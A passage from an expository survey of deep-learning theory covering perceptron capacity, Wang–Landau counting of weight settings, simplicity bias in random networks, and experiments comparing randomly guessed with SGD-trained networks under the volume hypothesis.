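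Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, proved both assumptions with interval arithmetic, in which a computer calculates a range certain to contain the true value. The capacity lies between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600. Two AI systems, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex, did most of the work in long unattended sessions after Shmalo set the goal. Interval arithmetic guarantees the arithmetic but not the formulas, so it could not have caught two mistakes, one of them a wrong sign, that cross-checks found. Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, treat the capacity as established and prove that almost every solution is isolated from the others.

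### Counting with a reweighted random walk

These formulas assume random data. For real data, Mele and colleagues counted settings by computer. Wang and Landau's *An efficient, multiple range random walk algorithm to calculate the density of states* introduced the method they used, for models of magnets. The spins in these models point up or down, much like weights of ±1.

The aim is to find $g(E)$, the number of settings that make $E$ errors on the training data. Drawing settings at random doesn't work, because nearly all of them have a typical number of errors and the rare levels never come up. Wang–Landau sampling takes a random walk that is steered away from the common levels:

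1. Set the running count $g(E)$ to 1 for every level $E$, start a tally of visits at zero, and choose a factor $f$, usually $e \approx 2.718$.
2. Flip a few weights at random, and find the new number of errors $E'$.
3. Accept the change with probability $g(E)/g(E')$, or always if that ratio is above 1. Otherwise keep the old setting.
4. Multiply the running count of the current level by $f$, and add one to its tally.
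5. Repeat from step 2 until the tally is nearly flat, for example until every level has at least 80% of the average number of visits. Then reset the tally, replace $f$ by its square root, and carry on.
6. Stop when $f$ is very close to 1. Scale the counts so that they add up to $2^N$.

In the first section's example, each of 100 inputs fixes the sign of one weight. One setting makes no errors, 100 settings make one error, and about $10^{29}$ make 50 errors. Suppose the running counts are already right and the walk flips one weight at a time. From the perfect setting, every flip leads to one error, but the walk accepts it with probability 1/100. From a setting with one error, only one flip in 100 leads to the perfect setting, and the walk always accepts it. Both moves therefore have probability 1/100, so the walk spends equal time at the two levels. The same is true of every other pair of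 neighbouring levels, so the walk spends as much time at the single perfect setting as among the $10^{29}$ settings with 50 errors.

The running counts start out wrong but correct themselves. If a count is too low, the walk visits that level too often, and each visit raises the count. Shrinking $f$ makes the corrections finer. Wang and Landau tested the method on a magnet with 1,024 spins, for which the exact answer is known. The logarithms of their counts were off by 0.035% on average.

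### How patterns in the data change the count

Mele and colleagues began with random inputs and took the labels from another perceptron with weights of ±1, so at least one perfect setting always existed. The density of states was a bell curve centred on 50% errors. Random labels also give a bell curve on average, because each setting's number of errors is then like the number of heads in $P$ coin tosses, one for each example. With 100 examples, a perfect score lies ten standard deviations from the middle.

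They then tested the perceptron on telling handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST. The density still peaked at 50% errors, but it fell almost in a straight line on either side. It kept this non-Gaussian shape when they added a hidden layer. When the network had to tell several digits apart, the peak moved to the error rate of random guessing, which would be 90% for ten digits.

Images of the same digit resemble one another, so a setting that gets one of them right tends to get many right. Many settings also give every image the same answer. So when Mele and colleagues used more images of one digit than of the other, the peak split in two and moved outwards, because a setting that always answers "one" makes few errors if most images are ones and many if most are zeros. With random inputs, unequal classes did not move the peak.

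One experiment tested which features of the data mattered, using artificial data sets of 60 points in 41 dimensions. The points formed two clouds, one for each class. When the clouds overlapped, most settings got about half the points wrong. When the clouds were far apart on opposite sides of the origin, most settings got either every point right or every point wrong. Reversing all the weights reverses every answer, so these two groups of settings are equally large, and the working fraction approaches one half.

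If those 60 points had random labels, the average working fraction would be about $10^{-18}$. With 41 weights of ±1, the chance that even one setting worked would be less than one in 500,000.

The working fraction also depends on the directions of the clouds. Suppose each cloud is so tight that all its points lie in nearly the same direction from the origin, and the two directions are $\theta$ degrees apart. The clouds then behave like the pair of inputs in the first section, and the working fraction is about $\theta/360$, however many points there are. At 40 degrees, 11% of settings work and 78% give every point the same answer. Mele and colleagues found that the average images of two MNIST digits are generally less than 90 degrees apart. They also made artificial copies of the digits that kept only simple statistics of each class, and the position of the peak depended mostly on the difference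 between the class averages.

Wrong labels undo the effect. The more labels Mele and colleagues reversed in well-separated clouds, the closer the peaks moved back to 50%. A setting that separates the clouds gets every mislabelled point wrong. To fit those points too, the weights must meet an extra condition for each one, and few settings meet them all.

You can tell little about how rare the working settings are from the number of examples alone. Fitting 60 points in two tight clouds imposes hardly more than one condition on the weights, while fitting 60 random labels imposes 60. Bernstein and Yue found the same two extremes in infinitely wide networks.

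### Why the counts do not carry over to large networks

Wang–Landau sampling is slow because every step requires running the network on the whole data set. Pakman and colleagues used it on image classifiers with 76,000 to 152,000 weights of ±1 and at most 600 training images, to compare settings by their test accuracy. Their longest run took 645 hours, with each of several walks making nearly a billion steps. Even then they covered only settings with five or fewer training errors, so the results give the relative numbers of such settings but not what fraction of all settings they make up.

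Ordinary networks also have continuous weights, so one has to measure volumes under a reference distribution. Mele and colleagues note that physicists have adapted the method to continuous quantities. But Pakman and colleagues caution that their own networks differ from typical continuous ones and are not meant as models of large-scale training.

The capacities are even harder to apply to language models. They describe a single unit that must memorise random labels without any errors. A language model has many layers, and its training text usually contains far more tokens than it has weights. The model does not have to predict every token correctly, and many tokens are partly predictable from the others. Treating each token as a separate random label would greatly overstate the number of conditions on the weights, and nobody has measured how many independent conditions ordinary text imposes.

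## Why do random weights favour simple functions?

A network with hidden layers can compute vastly more functions than a perceptron, but random weights produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones. So when a task has a simple solution, the fraction of weight settings that work can be much larger than the number of examples would suggest.

### From weights to functions

The parameter-function map takes each setting of the weights to the function that the network computes with it. Many settings can lead to the same function $f$, so a distribution over settings gives each function a probability:

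$$P(f) = \int \mathbb{1}[\text{the network with weights } w \text{ computes } f]\; \rho(w)\, dw.$$

Here $\rho$ is the density of the reference distribution, and the bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not, so $P(f)$ is the share of random settings that compute $f$. For the distance network in the first section, the function that gives zero for every pair of inputs between 0 and 1 has a probability of 1/16. The working fraction for a task is the sum of $P(f)$ over all the functions that do the task well enough.

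If a network's output can be any number, two random settings of its weights almost never compute exactly the same function, so researchers can't usefully count how often each function appears. They therefore use Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. Seven inputs have $2^7 = 128$ possible combinations of values. A Boolean function of seven inputs gives a 0 or 1 for each combination, so there are $2^{128}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, such functions.

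In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) drew random weights for a ReLU network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output. They confirmed that the network can compute almost all of the $2^{128}$ functions. In their largest sample, of ten billion settings, some functions came up many times. If every function had been equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice would have been less than one in $10^{18}$.

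The probabilities closely followed Zipf's law, in which the function ranked $r$ has a probability proportional to $1/r$. The probabilities must add up to one, which fixes the constant of proportionality, so the most common function should take about 1.1% of all draws, and the million most common together about 16%. If the law holds all the way down the ranking, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. This is an extrapolation, because a sample of ten billion draws covers only about the top ten of those orders.

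### Why a complicated function cannot be common

You can describe a function by its position in a list, as with Pythia 31M in the second section. If the list runs from the most to the least probable function, one that comes up once in a thousand draws is among the first thousand, so its position takes at most ten bits. Whoever receives the description also needs a program that recreates the list. It only has to specify the architecture, the distribution of the weights and the number of inputs, and then work through the possible settings of the weights. The program would take absurdly long to run, but it is short and the same for every function.

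The length in bits of the shortest program that prints a function's answers is called its Kolmogorov complexity, $K(f)$. The argument shows that $K(f)$ is at most about $\log_2(1/P(f))$ plus a constant $c$, the length of the program that makes the list. Rearranging gives

$$P(f) \le 2^{-K(f)+c}.$$

Each extra bit of complexity halves the upper limit on a function's probability. No program can calculate $K(f)$ for every function, so Valle Pérez and colleagues use a practical version of the bound, $P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}$. Here $\tilde K$ is an estimate of the complexity, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on the function.

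This is only an upper bound, so it rules out common complicated functions, but a simple function may still be rare. Even a network that gave all $2^{128}$ functions the same probability would satisfy it. Valle Pérez and colleagues accept that the bound shows what form a bias would take but does not prove that networks are biased. The constant is also a problem in small systems, because a program that simulates a network may well be longer than a list of 128 answers. The argument is therefore useful only for functions of many more inputs. For seven inputs, the evidence is the sampling, in which every common function had a low estimated complexity.

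Those estimates came from Lempel–Ziv compression, which splits a string into chunks and counts the different ones. A string of 128 zeros gets the lowest score. The digits of $\pi$ get a high score, although a short program can print them. Valle Pérez and colleagues tried other measures, including the size of the smallest logical formula for the function and how often changing an input changes the output. All of them showed the same trend, but they sometimes disagree about whether a particular function is simple. The parity function, which reports whether the number of ones in the input is odd, takes only a few words to describe. Yet changing any input changes its output, and listing when it is true takes 64 separate cases. Parity is also hard for networks to learn.

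### How strong the bias has to be

Complicated functions far outnumber simple ones. Only $2^K$ descriptions are $K$ bits long, so fewer than one in a thousand of the $2^{128}$ functions has a description shorter than 118 bits. If random weights produced every function with equal probability, they would nearly always produce a complicated one.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues argue in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025) that the bias in ordinary networks is just strong enough to cancel this growth. If $P(f)$ falls as $2^{-K}$ while the number of functions rises as $2^K$, a random network is about equally likely to land at any complexity $K$. With a slightly weaker bias, it would land mostly on complex functions. Suppose $P(f)$ fell as $2^{-0.8K}$. A function of complexity 20 would still be about $10^{24}$ times as likely as one of complexity 120, but there are $2^{100}$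 times as many functions of complexity 120, so the network would land on one of those about a million times as often.

To test this, Mingard and colleagues used a network whose bias towards simple functions they could adjust. It had ten layers of 40 units, with ReLU replaced by tanh, a smooth function that squashes every number into the range from −1 to 1. They increased the spread of the random weights, $\sigma_w$, from 1 to 8. Large weights put the network in what physicists call the chaotic regime, where most units output values close to −1 or 1. A small difference between two inputs flips the sign of a few units in the first layer, these flip more in the next, and after several layers the two similar inputs give unrelated outputs.

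At $\sigma_w = 1$ the network computed functions of every level of complexity about equally often, as predicted. At $\sigma_w = 8$ it nearly always computed a complicated function, even though Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function.

They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit any such training set, and picking one at random, with equal chances for each, is no better than tossing a coin for each test input. Both networks fitted the training data perfectly. When the target function was simple, the chaotic network made many more errors on the test inputs, because it usually learned a function more complicated than the target. When the target was very complicated, both networks did badly. On one task with 100 training inputs,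 Mingard and colleagues found no solution with a complexity below about 70 in 10,000 samples from the chaotic network, and none above about 70 from the other network.

In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one referee called the setting "extremely unrealistic" because nobody uses ten-layer networks on seven Boolean inputs. Mingard and colleagues replied that physicists learn about magnets from equally simplified models, and that calculations for infinitely wide networks gave very similar results. They also trained larger tanh networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Larger initial weights and more layers again led to more errors on new images. These networks are too big for anyone to list their functions, so the evidence that the same explanation applies to them is indirect.

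Another referee objected that theorists already understand why very wide networks generalise, because such networks behave like kernel methods, an older family of learning algorithms. Mingard and colleagues reply in the published paper that kernel theory describes how a network's bias must match the data for learning to succeed, but does not explain why the two match so often.

### Which parts of a network set the bias

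The experiment with tanh shows that the preference for simple functions depends on the network's architecture and initialisation. For ReLU networks, the spread of the initial weights, $\sigma_w$, matters much less. Mingard and colleagues found that changing it barely altered the preference, and Valle Pérez and colleagues got similar curves whether they drew the weights from bell-shaped or uniform distributions. As in the first section, rescaling a ReLU layer's weights has little effect on a yes-or-no answer.

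In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compared many network designs. They took networks with two inputs and random weights, evaluated each one on a grid of points, and treated the outputs as a greyscale picture. Simple functions produce broad, smooth patches, while complicated ones produce fine detail. They measured complexity by how much high-frequency detail a picture had, the order of the polynomials needed to reproduce it, and how well it compressed. The three measures largely agreed.

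Virtually all random ReLU networks gave simple pictures, at any depth and with weights of any size. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped functions in place of ReLU, the pictures became much more complicated as the network got deeper or its weights larger. Other parts of the design also had an effect:

| Change to the design | What it does | Effect on random functions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Gives the values in each layer a standard mean and spread | Larger weights no longer add complexity |
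| Residual connections | Add each layer's input to its output | Complexity stays very low at any depth |
| Multiplicative interactions | Multiply values inside the network by one another, as attention does | Complexity rises |
| Greater width | Puts more units in each layer | None |

Language models combine parts that favour simple functions with parts that favour complex ones. Teney and colleagues repeatedly gave random weights to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and had each version generate 100 tokens. The sequences were fairly repetitive. Replacing the model's usual activation function with ReLU made them more repetitive, while tanh or sine made them less repetitive.

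They also built a network with no preference for low frequencies. With random weights, it computes functions that look like white noise. SGD can train it, but it is practically useless, because fitting the training data does not make its outputs sensible on other inputs.

Teney and colleagues tested whether a network ends up simple after training only because it started out simple. They took an architecture that favours simplicity and gave it initial weights that computed a complicated function. Training did not lead it to a complicated solution. They conclude that the architecture shapes both the functions that random weights compute and the functions that training finds.

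EleutherAI tried to confirm these results with local volume. If complicated functions occupy less of weight space, random networks with more layers and larger weights should have smaller local volumes. The group varied the depth, the activation function and the size of the weights, measured 100 random networks for each combination, and found no such pattern. This counts against using local volume as a stand-in for simplicity, and EleutherAI doubts that any single number can capture a network's bias. The finding doesn't refute the sampling results, because $P(f)$ adds up all the regions that compute a function and local volume covers only one of them.

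### When the simple answer is wrong

A preference for simple functions helps only if the function to be learned is simple. Averaged over all possible functions, all learning methods do equally well on inputs they have not seen. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that their network did no better than guessing when the function was random.

Some targets are complex by these measures but not random. Teney and colleagues trained networks to add up several whole numbers, divide the sum by $M$, and report whether the remainder was at most half of $M$. As the sum grows, the correct answer switches back and forth, more often when $M$ is small. ReLU networks learned the task for $M = 10$. For 7 and 4, they could fit every training example but failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions after Teney and colleagues tuned the scale of the values inside them.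 Others failed at every scale, so matching the complexity of the task does not guarantee that a network will learn it.

The simplest function that fits the training data can also be a shortcut. In another experiment, Teney and colleagues placed a band of colour beside each handwritten digit, and made the training labels match both the digit and the strength of the colour. Networks that strongly favoured simple functions learned the colour instead of the digit. Those with a moderate preference did best at recognising digits. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues more generally against trusting simple solutions to problems, such as vision, that resisted engineers for decades. Such solutions probably rely on superficial features, in which case they will fail when conditions change.

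### How spare weights make simple functions common

The bound from information theory explains why complicated functions are rare, but not why simple ones are common. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves that a function takes up a sizeable share of weight space if a small network can compute it.

They introduce the idea with computer programs. Suppose each program is a string of 1,000 random bits, and the computer ignores everything after the first "END". A program that needs 20 bits, including its "END", has probability $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million, because the other 980 bits can be anything. The probability would be the same if the strings had a billion bits. If the language allowed no leftover bits, so that every valid program was equally likely, short programs would lose this advantage.

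In a neural network, the weights attached to unused units act as the leftover bits. Suppose a small network, called the teacher, computes the target function with 100 inputs and one hidden layer of 5 units. A larger network, the student, has the same inputs but 1,000 hidden units, so it has 101,000 weights. Each weight takes one of 16 values, including zero, with equal probability. The student computes the target if:

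- its first 5 hidden units have the same weights as the teacher's, which fixes 500 weights into them and 5 out of them;
- the weights out of the other 995 units are all zero, which fixes 995 more.

The remaining 99,500 weights feed units whose output goes nowhere, so they can take any values. Only 1,500 weights matter, and the probability of the target function is at least

$$16^{-1500} = 2^{-6000}.$$

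Each complete setting of the student's weights has a probability of only $2^{-404{,}000}$. The target's true probability is higher than $2^{-6000}$, because that figure includes only one way of copying the teacher.

In networks with more layers, each copied unit must also be unaffected by the spare units in the layer before it, which fixes many more weights. Buzaglo and colleagues show that fewer numbers need to be fixed if each unit has its own multiplier, as in several common designs. Setting a spare unit's multiplier and added constant to zero switches it off, so only two numbers need to be fixed for each spare unit.

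The proof relies on weights that can be exactly zero. Continuous weights have zero probability of being exactly zero, so the spare units can only be nearly silent. Buzaglo and colleagues extend the result to continuous weights in networks with one hidden layer, as long as no training example lies too close to the boundaries where the teacher's units switch or its answer changes. But when they drew inputs from a bell curve, some examples lay so close to these boundaries that the new bound was no better than the old one. The theorem also assumes that a small teacher exists, and does not show that real tasks have one.

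### How much data guess and check needs

A function's probability also determines how many examples guess and check needs to find it or something close to it. Let $p$ be the probability that random weights compute the target function exactly. Guess and check stops when it draws weights that do so, if not earlier, so it tries at most about $1/p$ settings.

The danger is that it stops earlier, at a bad function that happens to fit the training data. Call a function bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of all inputs. It gets a random example right with probability at most $1-\epsilon$, and gets $n$ independent examples right with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\epsilon n}$. Over $1/p$ tries, the chance that any bad function fits is therefore at most about $e^{-\epsilon n}/p$. To keep this below some small number $\delta$, it is enough to have

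$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/p) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}.$$

The number of tries is itself random, so the theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues has $3\ln(2/\delta)$ in place of $\ln(1/\delta)$.

The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/p$. For the student above, $p$ is at least $2^{-6000}$, so about 83,500 examples are enough to be 99% sure of an error below 5%. If only one setting of all 101,000 weights computed the target, the same formula would give 5.6 million. The theorem also implies that, with enough data, nearly all the settings that fit the training set generalise well, which is the volume hypothesis. Pakman and colleagues therefore regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias rather than a separate explanation.

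The guarantee concerns the amount of data, not the time. Finding the target by guessing could take up to about $10^{1806}$ tries.

Valle Pérez and colleagues applied a related bound to real images. This bound replaces $p$ with the probability that random weights fit the whole training set, which they estimated with formulas for infinitely wide networks. They divided the ten MNIST digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and used 10,000 training images. For a convolutional network, a standard design for images, the bound on the average error was 13.4%, and networks trained with SGD had an error of 2.3%. On CIFAR-10, also divided into two classes, the bound was 48.5% and the actual error was 32%.

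These bounds imply that about one random setting in $10^{620}$ would fit the 10,000 digits, compared with an average of one in $10^{3010}$ if the labels were random. For the photographs, it is about one in $10^{2900}$, so the bias towards simple functions helps much less there. Applying the bound to trained networks also assumes that SGD finds functions roughly in proportion to their probability under random guessing, and experiments comparing guessed with trained networks have given conflicting results.

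## Do randomly guessed networks generalise as well as trained ones?

With training sets of a few dozen images, guessed networks do clearly worse than trained ones. With hundreds of images the gap is usually smaller, and one group found that typical settings did better than trained ones. The comparison bears on why networks generalise. A network with many more weights than training examples has plenty of settings that fit the examples but fail on new data, yet training seldom finds them. One explanation is that SGD favours settings that generalise, which researchers call its implicit bias. The rival explanation is the volume hypothesis, under which settings that generalise take up most of the volume of those that fit the training data, so almost any method that fits the data will find one.

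Chiang, Ni and colleagues named the hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023). They worked with an image classifier of just over 10,000 weights, and noted that some settings of those weights get every training image right and all 10,000 test images wrong.

### Three claims under one name

In its strongest version, the hypothesis is about individual functions. Let $P(f)$ again be the probability that random weights compute the function $f$, and let $P(S)$ be the probability that they fit the training set $S$. Guess and check rejects every setting that doesn't fit, so if $f$ fits the training data, it ends up with $f$ with probability

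$$P_{\text{guess}}(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}.$$

Statisticians call this distribution the Bayesian posterior. Under the sampling version of the volume hypothesis, SGD finds each function about as often as guess and check would. Suppose only three functions fit the data, and random weights compute them with probabilities $10^{-6}$, $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-9}$. In a thousand training runs, SGD should then find the most common function about 989 times, the next about 10 times and the rarest about once.

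Pakman and colleagues use a weaker version, which holds that, among settings with no training errors, those that do well on new data fill most of the volume. SGD and guessing could then find different functions, as long as the resulting networks were about equally accurate.

In Fan and colleagues' version of the volume hypothesis, gradient descent tends to land in basins with large volumes. The poisoned networks in the second section had unusually small basins, which fits this version. But measuring a few basins can't show what a typical network is like, because a great many small basins may together take up more volume than a large one. Scherlis and Belrose call their measurements broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis, but say that confirming or refuting any specific version needs more research.

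### Training the same network a million times

To test the sampling version, researchers must train a network enough times that the same functions keep coming up. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They trained it a million times from new random weights, stopping each run once the network got all 10,000 training images right. They counted two networks as computing the same function if they gave the same answers on 100 test images, which still allows $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, functions.

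Nobody could guess even one network that fits 10,000 images, let alone a million such networks, so Mingard and colleagues used a mathematical shortcut. As the layers of a random network get wider, its outputs on any set of images approach a joint Gaussian distribution. This limit is called a Gaussian process, and its covariances can be calculated from the network's architecture. A computer can then condition on the training labels and sample the outputs on the test images without choosing any weights.

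The two methods found mostly the same functions, and how often each function appeared usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The 913 functions found by both methods accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process samples. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each. The trained networks got 1.88% of the test images wrong on average, slightly more than the Gaussian process's 1.61%. On a small set of measurements of the ionosphere, with 301 training examples, networks trained with Adam did better than the Gaussian process, with an error of 4.59% against 5.41%.

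Mingard and colleagues conclude that the bias of random weights is the main reason networks generalise, and that the training method makes a smaller difference. Their evidence also covers several variants of SGD, pictures of clothing and a network that classified film reviews. It is the best evidence for the sampling version, but the random networks in the comparison were infinitely wide. Peleg and Hein object that the result may not carry over to practical networks, as do Pakman and colleagues.

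The main experiment also differed from guess and check in how it used the labels. It treated them as target numbers, +1 and −1, and the Gaussian process gave more weight to outputs close to those targets. Guess and check accepts any output with the right sign, however close to zero, so it accepts networks that barely get the training images right, and these may do worse on new ones. Mingard and colleagues also ran comparisons that conditioned only on getting the training images right, which required a further approximation. The frequencies were still strongly correlated but matched less closely, and the researchers suspect the approximation is the reason.

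### Guessing weights for sixteen images

Finding weights by actual random guessing is practical only for very small tasks. If each training image halves the number of settings that fit, 32 images take about four billion guesses and 64 images take about $2 \times 10^{19}$. Chiang and colleagues therefore used only two classes of images at a time, from MNIST or CIFAR-10, and between 2 and 32 training images. Their network was a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading digits. They drew all the weights uniformly at random between −1 and 1, and repeated this until they found settings that fit the training images.

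They then compared guessed and trained networks with similar losses and found that the two did about equally well on new images. In both groups, networks with lower losses generalised better, even though every network classified all its training images correctly.

The result depends on comparing guessed and trained networks at equal loss. Most guessed networks had higher losses than most trained ones, and Chiang and colleagues say that SGD would do much better if they compared all the networks together. If SGD helps by reaching low-loss settings that guessing seldom finds, matching the losses removes the advantage that the experiment is meant to detect.

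Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment and found a second problem: the starting weights were bad for SGD. In a two-class task, let $m$ be the output for the correct class minus the output for the wrong one. The usual loss for one image is

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{-m}\right), \qquad \text{with slope} \quad -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

At $m = 1$ the slope of the loss is about −0.27. At $m = 20$ it is about $-2 \times 10^{-9}$, so SGD hardly changes the weights. Weights drawn between −1 and 1 are large for this network and give large outputs, so once SGD gets all the training images right, the loss on each one is tiny and learning practically stops. The decision boundary, where the network's answer switches from one class to the other, then stays close to some of the training images.

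Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 networks with SGD and 2,000 by guessing. All of them correctly told zeros from sevens on the same 16 training images. With the original starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guessing averaged 82.8%. With the standard initialisation from the first section, SGD's average rose to 96.3%. Guessing didn't improve, because the new initialisation only rescales the layers, and rescaling a layer of a ReLU network doesn't change its answers.

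They also started SGD from settings that guess and check had already found. These networks made no training errors, so a method that only looked for a fit would have stopped there. In almost all cases, further training with SGD still improved their accuracy on new images. This suggests that on these tasks the settings that generalise best are rare even among those that fit, and that SGD moves towards them. The result counts directly against the version of the hypothesis about typical networks, at least for very small training sets.

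Peleg and Hein avoid comparing networks at equal loss, partly because the result depends on how one corrects the loss for the size of the weights. Multiplying all the weights by a large number lowers the loss without changing any answer. Chiang and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the output by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, each of which is the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights. This norm can greatly overstate how much a wide layer amplifies its input. For example, a layer that copies 100 numbers unchanged has a norm of 10.

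Peleg and Hein instead divided the output by its steepest slope found on any training or test image. Dividing a network's output by its true maximum slope gives a lower limit on how far an image lies from the decision boundary. With this correction, wider guessed networks did worse at a given loss, reversing the original finding with the Frobenius norms. The plain averages, which need no correction, stayed about the same.

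Chiang and colleagues also tested search methods that don't use gradients, with ten classes and 100 to 1,000 training images. One changed a single weight at a time, and another searched at random near the best setting so far. Both gave networks about as good as those from SGD, which suggests that gradients aren't essential for generalisation. But a search that improves a setting step by step isn't random guessing and may have its own biases, and Chiang and colleagues accept that these experiments don't directly support the volume hypothesis.

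### Typical settings that beat trained ones

In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used molecular simulation, a method from physics, to estimate volumes without random guessing. They treated the weights as the positions of atoms and the loss as the atoms' energy, then estimated the entropy, which is the logarithm of the volume, at each combination of training loss and performance on new data. For a given training loss, the performance with the highest entropy is how well a typical setting performs.

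The experiments covered four tasks, with training sets of 40 to 2,500 examples. At low training loss, typical settings generally did at least as well as networks trained with SGD. In one experiment, using a network with 362 weights and 250 MNIST training images, typical settings reached about 76% accuracy on new images, compared with about 68% for SGD. If that result held for networks in general, SGD's bias towards certain settings would make networks generalise worse.

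But the networks were small, and the advantage faded as they got wider. The journal version, *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), also reports a larger advantage in narrower networks. According to Pakman and colleagues, the advantage disappeared in one of the examples once the network was wide enough. SGD may train narrow networks poorly, which would explain part of the advantage. In a similar result from Peleg and Hein, the narrowest network did much better on new images after training on 400 images instead of a few dozen. It therefore had good settings that also fit the smaller set, but SGD did not find them when training on that set.

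### From 30 images to 600

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the earlier results conflicted because the training sets differed in size. They used Wang–Landau sampling, the steered random walk from the third section, to count settings by both training and test accuracy. Their networks had weights of ±1 and learned to sort images into ten classes. The base network scanned each image with six small filters and had a hidden layer of 64 units. A deeper one added a second layer of filters, and a wider one had 128 hidden units. They tested all three on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

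Among settings with no training errors, the number of settings peaked at one test accuracy and fell steeply on either side, so a random guess that fit the training data would almost certainly score close to that accuracy. The table gives that accuracy, followed by the average accuracy of networks trained with SGD and with full gradient descent, which uses all the training images at every step.

| Test accuracy (%): typical / SGD / full gradient descent | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
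|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 55.9 / 58.7 | 66.6 / 78.3 / 83.2 | 75.0 / 81.7 / 88.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 46.2 / 55.2 | 70.5 / 77.0 / 78.8 | 72.9 / 80.0 / 85.5 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 58.0 / 59.5 | 68.7 / 83.6 / 84.1 | 77.1 / 87.3 / 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 56.3 / 58.8 | 62.1 / 69.4 / 76.5 | 67.3 / 75.7 / 76.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 49.9 / 53.6 | 61.5 / 67.6 / 72.8 | 65.6 / 72.4 / 71.0 |
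| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 59.0 / 61.2 | 62.0 / 76.9 / 77.5 | 68.1 / 79.8 / 79.6 |

For the base network on MNIST, the gap between SGD and typical settings fell from 27.4 percentage points with 30 images to 11.7 with 300 and 6.7 with 600. Between 30 and 300 images, every gap in the table shrank by more than 40%.

The trend is less clear between 300 and 600 images, where eight of the twelve gaps shrank and four grew. The deeper network's gap on MNIST grew with both training methods, from 6.5 to 7.1 points for SGD and from 8.3 to 12.6 for full gradient descent. On Fashion-MNIST, the SGD gap grew from 7.3 to 8.4 points for the base network and from 6.1 to 6.8 for the deeper one. These increases are no larger than the usual spread between training runs, so they may be noise, but they don't support a steady decline.

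Trained networks generalised better than randomly guessed ones in all 36 comparisons. The smallest lead was 5.4 points, for the deeper network on Fashion-MNIST with 600 images and full gradient descent.

The comparison also depends on the training method. The weights can only be −1 or 1, so ordinary SGD can't change them in small steps. Pakman and colleagues therefore used a method that stores an adjustable number for each weight and uses only its sign when the network runs. This gave erratic results with small batches. For the base network on MNIST with 600 images, full gradient descent beat SGD by almost 7 points. It beat typical settings by 13.5 points, twice SGD's lead.

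The gap in percentage points shrinks partly because every method makes fewer errors when it has more data. Compared with full gradient descent, typical settings of the base network made 1.7 times as many errors on MNIST with 30 images, 2.0 times as many with 300, and 2.2 times as many with 600, so training's relative advantage grew. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The data support the claim that typical settings get much better with more examples, but whether they catch up with trained networks depends on the dataset and the measure.

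Pakman and colleagues also found that the peaks became sharper with more training data, for every network and both datasets. With 30 training images, the settings that fit vary a lot in how well they do on new images, so SGD could find unusually good ones. With 600, nearly all of them score about the same.

They believe this reconciles the earlier studies, because Peleg and Hein used up to 32 images and Yang and colleagues used more. But dataset size can't be the whole explanation. Yang and colleagues used 250 images in their MNIST experiment and found typical settings about 8 points ahead of SGD, while Pakman and colleagues used 300 and found them 6.5 to 14.9 points behind. The networks differed far more than the training sets. Yang and colleagues' network had 362 weights that could take any value, while Pakman and colleagues' networks had at least 76,000 weights of ±1. Nobody has yet varied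 the number of images, the number of weights and the type of weight in one experiment to find out which is responsible.

### Wider and deeper networks

Making a network wider or deeper gives it more weights, and the studies disagree about what this does to guessed networks:

| Study | Wider networks | Deeper networks |
|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | Better at equal loss | Not compared |
| Peleg and Hein | About the same | Worse |
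| Pakman and colleagues | Slightly better in five of six cases | Better in three cases, worse in three |

Peleg and Hein confirmed their results on LeNet, on a plain network without filters and on a small residual network. In each case, wider networks generalised better than narrower ones when trained with SGD, but about equally well when guessed at random. The chance that random weights fit the training images also stayed the same as width increased. They conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD, which puts the decision boundary further from the training images in wider networks.

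Adding layers made guessed networks generalise worse and made it harder to find one that fit the training data by guessing. Trained networks either got worse too or stayed the same, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general. Deep networks do very well when they have plenty of data, and Peleg and Hein suspect that guessed ones would too, but testing this would take too many guesses.

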